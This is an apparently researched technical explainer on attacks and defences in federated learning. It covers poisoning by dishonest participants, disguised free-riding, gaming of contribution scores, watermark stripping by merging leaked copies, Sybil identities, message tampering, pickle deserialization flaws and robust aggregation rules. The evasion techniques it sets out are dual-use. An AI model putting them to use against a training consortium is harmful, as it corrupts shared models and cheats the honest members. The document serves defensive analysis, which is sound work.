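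The lowest dishonest share that Mouri and colleagues tested was 1%, a hundred times the proposed limit for fabricated updates, so these results don't refute the argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues on its own terms. In a system with a million phones, a 20% share would mean infecting 200,000 of them. Attackers who don't coordinate save the cost of running a network of infected devices, but they still have to infect the devices. The scenario of malware attacking Gboard is hypothetical, and the real malware that Mouri and colleagues cite had other purposes. Their scoring is more informative, however, because they average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which captures a late collapse that a best-round score would miss.

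The better argument against plain averaging, which Shejwalkar and colleagues make themselves, is that one fabricated update can stop the model from learning. If the server places no limit on the size of an update, the share of dishonest participants mainly determines how long the attacker has to wait.

### Millions of phones and ten institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of training on phones to random selection, but their server picked only 25 to 50 participants per round, whereas Google's server for Gboard picked 6,500. If 0.01% of phones are dishonest, a round of 6,500 includes at least one of them about half of the time, so the wait for a dishonest phone to be selected would be short.

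| Setting | Dishonest | Picked per round | Rounds with at least one dishonest participant | One participant's share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting test by Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.01% of 34,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1 in 50 |
| Phones, in rounds as large as Gboard's | 0.01% | 6,500 | 48% | 1 in 6,500 |
| Simulation by Chen and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10 | 67% | 1 in 10 |
| Consortium of ten | 1 of 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 in 10 |

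Large rounds protect the model by diluting each phone's update. A dishonest phone has to multiply its update by thousands to outweigh those from 6,499 honest phones, which it can do only if nothing limits the size of updates.

An attacker may also need fewer phones than the billion installations suggest, because Google trains separate models for different languages and regions. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) estimates that the number of available phones ranged from 0.8 million for the model used in Portugal to 16.6 million for the one used in Brazil. For Portugal, 0.01% is about 80 phones, which would cost about $2,000 at $25 each, plus the cost of breaking into them and avoiding detection.

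Gboard's models had some protection because each phone capped the size of its update before sending it, as Xu and colleagues describe. The cap is part of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one user. A phone with false data but genuine software still applies the cap, so data poisoning has little effect in a round of 6,500 phones. An attacker who controls the software could skip the cap, because it runs on the phone. Google's newer system prevents this because its phones no longer compute updates.

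Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms and found that only three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic simulator Flower, list a robust aggregation rule. But 12 list differential privacy, which normally involves such a cap on updates, so a platform without a robust rule isn't necessarily defenceless. Operators may not switch on the rules or privacy features that a platform offers.

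Each phone also gets only a few turns. Xu and colleagues describe a timer that makes each phone wait before it can take part again. Daly and colleagues report that in the first 5,000 rounds of a longer training run for an English model, no phone took part more than eight times, and each phone's turns were at least 561 rounds apart. A phone that follows the rules therefore can't take part five times in a row, but the timer doesn't stop an attacker from using a different phone each time.

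In a consortium of ten, one dishonest member contributes a tenth of the updates in every round, so its influence isn't diluted among many participants and it never has to wait to be selected. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data did no harm under plain averaging in this kind of training, but they simulated only a small share of dishonest customers, whose data reached 50 institutions. A dishonest bank could fabricate the update itself and, under plain averaging, dictate the result.

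They consider this unlikely because institutions maintain their software professionally, have signed contracts and would risk criminal liability. Such deterrence is plausible for hospitals and banks, but plain averaging doesn't help the other members find out who cheated.

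## Free-riding and leaking the trained model

A consortium member usually plans to use the shared model and wants it to be good, so it has no reason to poison the model. But it may want to avoid the work of training (free-riding) or sell its copy of the trained model (leaking). The model can still work well in both cases, so tests of its quality don't reveal the misbehaviour.

### Updates without training

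The simplest free-rider returns the model unchanged, so its update is zero. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi call this plain free-riding in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020). The server can easily catch it by checking for zero updates.

A disguised free-rider adds random noise to the shared model to imitate honest updates, which are noisy because participants train on small random batches of their data. It can estimate a plausible amount of noise from the change between the first two shared models it receives, then reduce the noise from round to round, since honest updates also tend to shrink. Defences that look for outliers are of little use because the result stays close to the shared model.

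A free-rider can also send the difference between the last two shared models. This is the average of all participants' updates from the previous round, so it points in a plausible direction. Training still converges, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). Two free-riders who do this send identical updates, which makes them detectable unless they add noise.

Some free-riders have no data, while others hold theirs back. Those with data can train honestly for a few rounds and then stop, or claim more data than they train on, which gives their updates too much weight.

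### What free-riders do to the model

Let s be the share of all examples that plain free-riders declare. Federated averaging then gives:

new model = (1 − s) × honest average + s × old model

The honest average is the model that the honest participants would have produced from the same starting point without the free-riders. The free-riders therefore shorten each step but don't change its direction. The model stops moving only when the honest average equals the old model, and that point is the same for any s below 1.

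Suppose that honest participants alone would close half of the remaining distance to this point in each round:

| Share declared by free-riders | Distance closed per round | Rounds needed to close 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7 |
| One sixth | 42% | 9 |
| Half | 25% | 17 |
| 90% | 5% | 90 |

Fraboni and colleagues proved a more general result, using a simplified description of how training reduces the loss. On average, training with free-riders leads to the same final model, but the random variation around it grows with the amount of data they declare. In experiments with five honest participants, training was only slightly slower when free-riders declared up to half of the data. When they declared 90%, training was too slow to finish in a reasonable number of rounds, but accuracy was similar because the model had learned most of what it could early on.

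A free-rider that wants a good model should therefore declare little data. If rewards depend on declared data, it has the opposite incentive.

One free-rider in a consortium does little direct damage. The greater danger is probably that honest members will leave and take their data with them. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) gives the example of a hospital with good data that bears the costs and privacy risks while members with poor data share the benefits.

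Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. Some worried that members with less data gain unfairly, which can happen even if everybody is honest. All 21 said that their projects rely on established relationships and legal contracts. The contracts cover matters such as the training procedure and penalties for violations, but they don't show whether a member did the training.

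### Signals that give free-riders away

One way to spot a free-rider is to look at how the parameters moved during local training. For each parameter in one layer of the model, the participant counts the local steps in which that parameter changed by more than the average. After 20 steps, an honest participant reports a mixture of numbers between 0 and 20. A free-rider that has made up only the final result has no intermediate steps to count, so it typically reports only 0s and 20s. It can forge more convincing counts by making up every step.

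An earlier method, WEF-Defense, compares these counts between participants and adds them up over the rounds. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) found that two honest rounds at the start could be enough to hide a free-rider from WEF-Defense. Nakamura's method checks each round separately. The server has the past shared models, so it can calculate what a participant would report if it had copied the last change. The server then looks for participants whose counts are close to this forgery or unlike everyone else's.

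In the main tests, one of ten participants stopped training after two rounds. Nakamura measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of free-riding that the method catches (1 is perfect). The average score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack.

The method wrongly flagged honest participants more often when there were no free-riders, with a false-positive rate of 8.8% on income records and 9.7% on photographs, compared with 0.6% to 1.9% when a free-rider was present. Over the full training runs of 50 and 80 rounds, the higher rates amount to about four and eight false accusations per honest participant. This happens partly because one of the method's tests always marks the participant that deviates most. A further check on whether the suspects form a clearly separate group removes only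 some of these errors.

Leaving out the flagged updates hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the method is useful for deciding which updates to average but not for imposing fines. Several flags in a row are better evidence than one, but uneven data can also cause repeated errors. The lowest score, 0.861, came from unevenly distributed income records. In one of the five runs on those records, an honest participant's counts happened to resemble the forgery.

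The participants also supply the counts, and Nakamura acknowledges that a free-rider could learn from its own honest rounds how to forge them. But an auditor who repeats some of the training doesn't have to trust the participants' counts.

### Scoring what each member contributes

The server can measure how much each member improves the model instead of looking for signs of cheating. The best-known measure is the Shapley value, from game theory. A member's score is how much the model improves when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

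Suppose hospitals A and B have similar patients and hospital C has different ones. Training with A or B alone improves accuracy by 4 points, and training with C alone improves it by 6. Training with A and B together improves it by 6 points, with C and either of the others by 10, and with all three by 12.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
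| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

The scores add up to the full 12 points. A simpler measure, leave-one-out, scores each member by how much worse the model would be without that member. It gives A and B 2 points each and C 6, so 2 of the 12 points go to nobody. If A and B had identical data, both would get zero, because each could replace the other.

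*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the fairness rules that the Shapley value satisfies, including a score of zero for a member who adds nothing to any group. However, the score measures the effect of an update rather than the work behind it. A free-rider could still earn credit by resending the last change, which may well improve the model a little further.

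Calculating the Shapley value exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it means repeating the entire training for every possible group of members (*TRIP-Shapley*, 2025). Three members form 7 groups, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. In practice, servers approximate it. They can combine the updates they already have in different ways and test the results, without any new training. They can also sample some of the joining orders and skip rounds in which the model hardly improved.

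These shortcuts can make the scores almost meaningless. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave five members photographs with increasingly unreliable labels. Under plain averaging, an approximate Shapley method scored the member with correct labels at 0.203, one with 75% of its labels reassigned at random at 0.218, and one with completely random labels at 0.189. These differences were within the variation between runs. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) attributes such uncertainty to randomness in both training and approximation.

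A score that takes less computation did much better. It checks whether a member's update points in the same direction as the combined one, and it fell from 0.215 to 0.173 as the labels got worse. But free-riders can imitate that direction, and Nakamura notes that an earlier score based on similarity reportedly failed against those who resend the last change.

Members can also manipulate the scores. Pejo and colleagues simulated a member who knew the server's test data and saw the others' updates before sending its own. By fitting its update to the test data, the member raised its approximate Shapley score in a single round by an average of 54% to 160%, depending on the round and the data distribution. This often improved the shared model too, and the researchers say the attack "does deserve the elevated score". That is true only if the test data represent the model's intended use, because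 fitting an update to a known test can raise the score without making the model more useful elsewhere.

Lowering a rival's score took only 1% to 3% of the test data, but the attacker's own score always fell by more than the rival's, and repeating the attack visibly damaged the model. A member that cares only about its own reward has no reason to do this, but a competitor might.

Keeping the test data secret makes both attacks harder, but it doesn't help under secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum of the updates. Only the member can work out its leave-one-out model, by subtracting its own update from the sum. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that members would then have to calculate and report their own scores, which a selfish member could inflate. Any payment rule that relies on contribution scores has the same problems.

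### Proving where a leaked model came from

Every participant in ordinary federated averaging receives a working copy of the model and can sell or publish it. The others can't prevent this, but they can put a watermark in the model to prove that it is theirs. Some watermarks are patterns in the parameters, which can carry a long identifying code, but the owners need access to the model file to check for them. Others are unusual answers to secret test inputs, which work like a harmless backdoor. The owners can check for these even if the thief only offers the model as an online service.

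In a scheme called FedIPR, each participant adds its own watermark to the shared model so that it can prove its part in the training. But every participant receives a model with all the watermarks, so the watermarks don't show who leaked a copy. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) also warn in *FedTracker* that participants allowed to add watermarks could use that permission to insert real backdoors.

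In FedTracker, the server puts one watermark into the shared model to prove the group's ownership, and then a different 128-bit fingerprint into each participant's copy. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the server compares its fingerprint with those of all the participants and names the participant whose fingerprint matches most closely.

Shao and colleagues tested this with up to 50 participants and always identified the right one. The marks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also tried to remove the fingerprints:

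- Fine-tuning a copy for another 30 passes through a participant's data hardly changed the fingerprint.
- Storing the parameters with less precision, as 8-bit numbers, had almost no effect.
- Pruning, which sets the least important parameters to zero, ruined the model before it removed the fingerprint.
- Writing a new fingerprint over the old one weakened it, but the server still traced all 50 copies.

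FedTracker needs the model file to read a fingerprint, so a thief can avoid identification by selling only access to the model. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) instead gives each copy its own secret inputs and answers, which the server can check through ordinary queries. *EmbTracker* (2026) does the same for language models. No copy should give another copy's secret answers, or the server could accuse the wrong participant.

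### When leakers combine their copies

Two participants can average the parameters of their copies and leak the result. This takes no data and little computing power. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) tried this on copies marked with individual secret inputs and found that the merged model kept its accuracy but lost most of its marks. A single participant enrolled under two names could do the same. FedTracker's tests did not cover this attack, and *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that its fingerprints lack a code designed to resist it.

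BlackCATT uses such a code. All copies share 250 secret images, but the server randomly draws a separate list of answers for each copy. Suppose the leaked model gives an answer that each copy had a 10% chance of receiving. Participants whose copies have that answer gain 3 suspicion points, and all others lose a third of a point. An innocent participant's score stays around zero on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0), while a leaker's score grows with each matching answer. During training, the server also simulates mergers and adjusts the copies so that a merged model still gives an answer from one of the originals.

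The results, from tests with 20 participants, depended on when the leakers took their copies:

| Leaked model | Leakers | Missed, 10-category photographs | Missed, 100-category photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Final version | 5 | 54% | 0% |
| Version from round 250, checked with the final secret images | 2 | 100% | 72% |
| Version from round 250, checked with the images from that round | 2 | 63% | 8% |

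Leaks of the early version are a serious weakness, because by round 250 of 1,500 the model was already within about 1.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. The server adjusts the secret images during training, so it should at least keep the old ones. When leakers of the final version also pruned and fine-tuned the merged model, detection remained likely with up to three leakers on the first dataset and four on the second.

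Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues write that researchers often regard a detection rate of about 50% as a sufficient deterrent. At that rate, the loss from being caught has to exceed the gain from selling the model, according to the deterrence formula given earlier.

A penalty on this scale requires reliable evidence. BlackCATT aims for at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, but the calculation assumes that the secret images are independent of the answers, which may not hold once the images are adjusted. With a different setting for the code, the researchers saw false accusations in some cases after heavy pruning and retraining. BlackCATT also assumes that the server is honest. A dishonest operator, who has every marked copy, could leak one to frame the participant it belongs to.

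## Attackers who are not enrolled

An outsider must get into the training before doing any of the harm described so far. They can do this by tapping the connection between a participant and the server, enrolling under false identities, taking over an honest participant's device, or exploiting a flaw in the software or hardware.

### Intercepting and altering traffic

In every round, participants receive the shared model and send back updates. If the connection is unencrypted, someone on the network can copy both. They then have the model without having contributed to it, and may be able to reconstruct some of the training data from the updates.

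*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) shows in simulations that an eavesdropper who sees only the uploads learns less if participants send changes to the model instead of the whole model. A change is of limited use without the model it applies to. Sending changes doesn't help against someone who also intercepts the shared model on its way to participants.

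An attacker who can alter messages is more dangerous. Li and colleagues describe a "middleman" who replaces messages between a participant and the server. The middleman can poison the model or plant a backdoor by replacing an update, without accessing the participant's device. They can also replace the shared model on its way to a participant, and so act as a dishonest server towards that participant.

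Mutual authentication prevents this. On an ordinary secure website, only the site proves its identity, through a protocol called TLS. In mutual TLS, both sides do. Each holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. Suppose that a hospital takes part in round 41:

1. The server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
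2. The hospital does the same, and the server looks it up in the list of members. The two sides agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server sends the shared model, the round number and a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hospital trains the model. It sends back its update, the round number and the random number, with a signature that covers all three and that only its private key can produce.
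5. The server checks the signature and both numbers before it accepts the update.

| What an attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording the traffic | The attacker gets encrypted data and can't read it |
| Posing as the server | The hospital breaks off at step 1 |
| Posing as the hospital | The server breaks off at step 2 |
| Changing the update on its way | The signature no longer matches |
| Resending the hospital's update from round 40 | The signature is genuine, but the random number is out of date |
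| Sending a false update from the hospital's own computer | The server accepts it, because the key, numbers and signature are all genuine |

Real systems often use a simpler version. In the Flower framework, each participant signs the current time whenever it contacts the server. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* explains that the default mode prevents impersonation and replay but lets any machine connect. A stricter mode requires encryption and admits only participants whose keys the operator has registered. NVIDIA FLARE, another framework, uses mutual TLS by default. According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, participants log in once, and the server gives them a token and a signature to attach to every message. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes the fuller version, in which the signature covers both the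 update and a fresh random number.

For penalties, a participant's signature on the update itself is stronger evidence than a signed timestamp or a token from the server. The signature lets the server prove to others who sent the update, and the server can't forge it to frame an honest participant. The timestamp or token proves only that the participant connected.

### One attacker with many identities

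Authentication shows that a message comes from a registered key, but not that different keys belong to different people. If registration is free, one attacker can enrol as many participants as they like, each with a valid key. With these Sybil identities, the attacker can carry out any attack that a group of colluding insiders could.

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each of whom had images of only one digit. They then added false participants with images of 1s labelled as 7s. One such participant made the model read 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two identities were enough because only one honest participant had correct images of 1s. With more evenly spread data, the attacker would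 need more identities.

That is a problem for any defence that counts heads. Such defences assume that dishonest participants stay below some share of the total, often a half or a third. To reach a share s among n honest participants, an attacker has to add this many identities:

n × s / (1 − s)

To make up 10% of participants alongside a million honest phones, an attacker needs about 111,000 identities. If each one requires a $25 phone, they cost about $2.8 million in total. If one computer can imitate many phones, the cost may be a small fraction of that. The proof behind the defence remains valid, but it assumes that the attacker's share is small, and the attacker can now choose that share.

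Fung and colleagues therefore designed FoolsGold, a defence that requires no assumption about the number of attackers. It relies on Sybil identities with the same goal sending updates that point in similar directions, which honest participants with different data usually don't do. The server measures the angle between each pair of participants' updates. It barely changes the weight of a participant whose updates are unusual, and reduces the weight of one whose updates closely resemble another's, to zero if necessary.

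FoolsGold largely prevented the attack on the digit model even with 990 Sybil identities against ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to many others, failed when more than about a third of participants were Sybils. With uneven data, it removed honest participants because the Sybil updates lay closer together than the honest ones.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates resemble nobody else's. In one such test, it penalised an honest participant for apparently colluding with the attacker, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences. FoolsGold also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Attackers who know the method can add noise that makes their updates look different but cancels out in the sum. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, which *Towards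 Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also criticises. A round with 6,500 phones would need about 21 million comparisons.

False participants don't need any data either. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) had them choose a model with random parameters, which is no better than guessing, and send enlarged updates that pulled the shared model towards it. The effects accumulated because the updates pulled towards the same model in every round. Random noise did much less damage, probably because its effects in different rounds partly cancelled out. With 10% false participants, pulling towards a fixed model reduced accuracy on shopping records by 32%. The server was using a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and the attack worked even though the server had been given the number of false participants.

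Cao and Gong present this as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that attackers could control only a tiny share of phones. That estimate was for hacking real phones, whereas free software can imitate several Android phones on one computer. The objection is sound wherever the server can't tell an imitation from a real phone. But to reach a 10% share of an app with a billion installations, an attacker would still need more than 100 million imitations. The experiments were simulations, so they don't show that a live service would admit so many. The false participants in *MPAF* also send identical updates in a given round, which a similarity check like FoolsGold's should detect unless the attacker disguises them.

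### Making identities expensive

Another approach is to make each identity hard to obtain. In a consortium, the simplest way to do this is named membership. According to NVIDIA, the administrator of an NVIDIA FLARE project issues every organisation a "startup kit" with its certificate and private key. An outsider then has to steal a kit or persuade the administrator that an invented hospital is real. Named membership also shuts out honest strangers, so it doesn't suit projects that anyone may join, and vetting millions of phone owners one by one would be impractical.

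Device checks suit phones better. The server can require proof, such as hardware attestation, that a participant is a real device running the approved program. This excludes emulated phones, so each identity costs an attacker at least as much as a device. It doesn't exclude an attacker who owns many real phones and feeds them false data, and it may exclude honest people whose devices lack the required hardware.

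Open projects can ask for a deposit for each identity. An attacker who wants a thousand identities then needs a thousand deposits, which excludes attackers without enough money. The requirement also excludes honest participants who can't afford to lock up even one deposit. A wealthy attacker gets the deposits back unless somebody proves that the attacker cheated.

A system can also limit participants to one update per round without learning who they are. In *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a design for training object detection in road traffic, participants sign updates anonymously, but the stations that check the signatures can tell when the same participant has signed twice in a round. The stations can't link signatures from different rounds, so they can't build up a record of a repeat offender. The limit depends on careful enrolment, since an attacker who enrols ten times gets ten updates per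 round.

### Taking over an honest member's device

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares attacks by their difficulty and impact, and ranks using false participants as the simplest. Taking over a real participant is harder, but it gives the attacker genuine data, a valid key and a clean record, along with an insider's ability to fabricate updates and plant backdoors. The barriers described above don't help, because the real participant has already passed the checks and paid any deposit.

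An outsider may sometimes need only a password to gain access. FLIP is an open-source platform on which healthcare institutions train medical-imaging models together. Its login page did not limit login attempts in versions up to 0.1.1, according to VulDB's *londonaicentre FLIP up to 0.1.1 excessive authentication*. Attackers could keep guessing passwords or try ones stolen from other websites, although VulDB rates the flaw as difficult to exploit.

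Training frameworks mostly rely on owners to protect their devices. NVIDIA assumes all participating machines are physically secure and leaves matters such as firewalls to each site's IT department. A hospital with weak security can therefore endanger the whole consortium.

Once someone notices a break-in, the operator can block the stolen key. *Privacy and Security Controls*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, recommends giving each participant its own certificate, linking its identity to the activity logs, and revoking the certificate if the participant leaves or an attacker compromises it. In Flower, removing a participant is permanent, so a hospital that has cleaned up its computers needs a new key to return. Revoking a key prevents further false updates but doesn't remove earlier ones from the model.

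Penalties work badly here, because they fall on the hacked hospital while the attacker loses nothing. The penalties may still encourage members to secure their computers. But if members expect a fine whenever they report a break-in, they have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Flaws in the software and hardware

An attacker who takes over the server gains its operator's powers, which are greater than any insider's. For example, they can change the shared model directly, whatever aggregation rule the server uses.

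Federated training frameworks have repeatedly had the same type of flaw in how they decode messages. An update arrives as a string of bytes, which the server has to turn back into a data structure. Pickle, a common Python tool for this, can run code contained in the message, so an attacker can use a malicious message to take control of the machine that reads it. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in older versions of NVIDIA FLARE. An attacker on the network needed no special privileges to exploit it, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) reports that vantage6, another framework, also used pickle by default before version 4.0.0.

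NVIDIA FLARE now uses its own format, FOBS, which accepts only approved types of data. NVIDIA states that this prevents a message from running code. However, *CVE-2026-24186* (CVE Program, 2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, disclosed in April 2026 that a malicious FOBS message might run code. The attacker needed only low-level access, and the flaw's severity score was 8.8 out of 10. *CVE-2026-24178* (CVE Program, 2026) describes a worse flaw, scored 9.8, in the system that manages FLARE's users, which an attacker could exploit without an account. Certificates and signatures offer little protection if the software that manages access is flawed. Version 2.7.2 fixes both flaws and a third one, according to *Security Bulletin* (Vulners, 2026).

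Other frameworks had flaws of varying severity in 2026:

- PySyft lets outside researchers submit programs to run on a data owner's server. In versions up to 0.9.5, the server ran an approved program without isolating it from the rest of the system, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) explains. The software didn't check for dangerous operations, so safety depended on whoever approved the program.
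- FedML had a flaw in the way its server reads messages, which attackers could exploit remotely in versions up to 0.8.9. The developer did not respond to the report, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026).
- FATE could expose data to the wrong session in versions up to 2.2.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14621* (2026) rates this as minor and difficult to exploit, but in early July a method of attack was public and the developers had not yet accepted a fix.

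Flower and OpenFL appear to have no comparable notices, though they may still have flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flower package* concerns an unrelated program also called Flower.

Operators can reduce these risks by updating software promptly, isolating submitted programs and limiting which machines can reach the server. GovTech Singapore also advises against exposing participants' machines broadly to the network.

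Attackers can also tamper with the firmware or operating system beneath the training software. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning by the security firm Eclypsium that such changes could alter a model's behaviour. The warning is about AI systems in general, but in federated training the same tampering could falsify a participant's update or, on the server, the shared model.

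In June 2025, Spain's data protection agency and the EU's data protection supervisor jointly issued *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. It warns that federated training creates threats to data integrity that other designs don't have, and that operators should not assume updates are anonymous.

None of these notices, studies or guidelines documents an attack on a deployed federated system. Fung and colleagues demonstrated their attacks in simulations, as did Cao and Gong, and a vulnerability notice shows only that an attack was possible. As of 29 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the two NVIDIA flaws, but they had been published only a day earlier. Operators may also fail to notice an attack or choose not to disclose it, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

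## Aggregation rules that limit the effect of a dishonest update

Certificates and enrolment checks can't stop a false update that comes from a genuine member's computer. The server can still limit the damage by combining updates with a rule that is more robust than the plain average. Most such rules build on the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, the geometric median or clipping.

### Five rules on the same ten updates

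In the earlier example, nine participants send +1, a tenth sends −20, and the plain average is −1.1.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For each one, the server sorts the participants' values and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of values is even. Here the fifth and sixth values are both +1, so the result is +1.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but then drops a share β from each end and averages the rest. With β = 10%, the server drops the −20 and one +1, and the result is again 1. The server must set β at least as high as the dishonest share. If two participants sent −20 and β stayed at 10%, one false value would remain and the result would be −13/8, or about −1.6.

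Krum, the rule by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. Let n be the number of participants and f the number of dishonest ones the server allows for. Each update gets a score, which adds up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖update_i − update_j‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance over all parameters. Krum returns only the update with the lowest score. With n = 10 and f = 1, each score counts seven neighbours. An update of +1 scores 0 and the −20 scores 7 × 21² = 3,087, so Krum returns +1. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

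The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It has no direct formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it in steps. The server starts from a guess, such as the plain average, and calculates a new average in which each update's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the guess. If nine honest updates are at 1 and a false one is at −20, the plain average is −1.1. The honest updates are 2.1 away from it and the false one is 18.9 away, so each honest update gets nine times as much weight as the false one. The next three guesses are 0.74, 0.97 and 0.997. *FedSECA* (2024) stops after three steps in its experiments.

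Clipping limits the size of an update without changing its direction. If an update is longer than a limit C, the server multiplies it by C / ‖update‖ before averaging. If nine updates are 1 and one is −20, clipping with C = 2 changes the −20 to −2, and the average is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a refinement called centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point such as the previous round's result. If the reference point is 1, centred clipping changes the −20 to −1, which is 2 away, and the average is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

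The rules differ more when several participants cheat:

| Rule | One sends −20 | Four send −20 | Six send −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.1 | −7.4 | −11.6 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | −20 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 40% | 1 | 1 | −20 |
| Krum, f = 3 | 1 | 1 | −20 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 1 | −20 |
| Clipping, C = 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Clipping never gives the exact answer here, and with four dishonest participants its result is already in the wrong direction. But its result can't be larger than 2, whatever anyone sends. The other four robust rules give the correct answer until dishonest participants are in the majority, and then return the full false value.

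### How many dishonest participants a rule tolerates

According to the overview by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median require 2f + 1 < n, where n is the number of participants and f is the number who are dishonest. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. In a group of ten, the first three rules therefore tolerate at most four dishonest participants, and Krum tolerates three. The overview lists the same limit for centred clipping as for the median, but its inventors proved their guarantee only for a dishonest share of up to 10%.

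An aggregation rule that uses only the updates needs an honest majority. Suppose five participants send +1 and five send −20. Either group could be the honest one, and the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any result it returns will be wrong in at least one of them. To decide between the groups, it needs outside information, such as a trusted dataset of its own. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the server compares the other participants with a few who are known to be honest.

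These limits depend on how many participants are dishonest, regardless of which ones they are. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) points out that this is correct when there is a central server, because any false update the server accepts reaches everyone in the same round. If participants exchange models only with their neighbours in a network, a dishonest participant does more harm in some positions than in others.

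Staying below the limit doesn't make the result exact. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe each rule by a number κ (kappa), for which:

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (spread of the honest updates)

The spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. In the example it was zero, which is why four of the rules gave a perfect answer. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.13 for one dishonest participant in ten. With that share, and ignoring constant factors, κ is about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum, and 1.3 for the median and the geometric median. As the dishonest share approaches zero, κ approaches zero for the trimmed mean but 1 for the other three, so those three can be wrong even when everyone is honest.

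### A hospital with rare cases

Suppose nine hospitals each send +1 and a tenth, which treats patients with a rare disease, honestly sends −1. The correct result is the average, 0.8. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all return 1, as if the tenth hospital had not taken part. Clipping each update to a magnitude of at most 2 and then averaging gives 0.8, because every update is within the limit. A consortium that fined members whenever Krum discarded their updates would fine this hospital in every round.

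Taking the median of each parameter can discard every participant's training if each is in the minority on a different parameter. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each parameter is 0 and nobody's training has any effect. The word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked comes close to this. A median would leave a word's parameters unchanged if fewer than half of the round's participants had used that word, because the others send no change to those parameters.

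*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), by the researchers who proposed centred clipping, measured this loss. Twenty honest participants trained a model on handwritten digits, some of which were much more common than others. Centred clipping lost no accuracy from the uneven data. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The last three figures correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits.

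A cleverer rule could not solve the problem completely. The correct result is 0.8 if the tenth hospital is honest and 1, the average of the other nine, if it is dishonest. The server can't tell which, so its best compromise is 0.9, which is off by 0.1 either way. This unavoidable error grows with how much honest participants can differ. If an honest hospital might send −20, the two possible answers are −1.1 and 1, and no rule can guarantee an error below 1.05.

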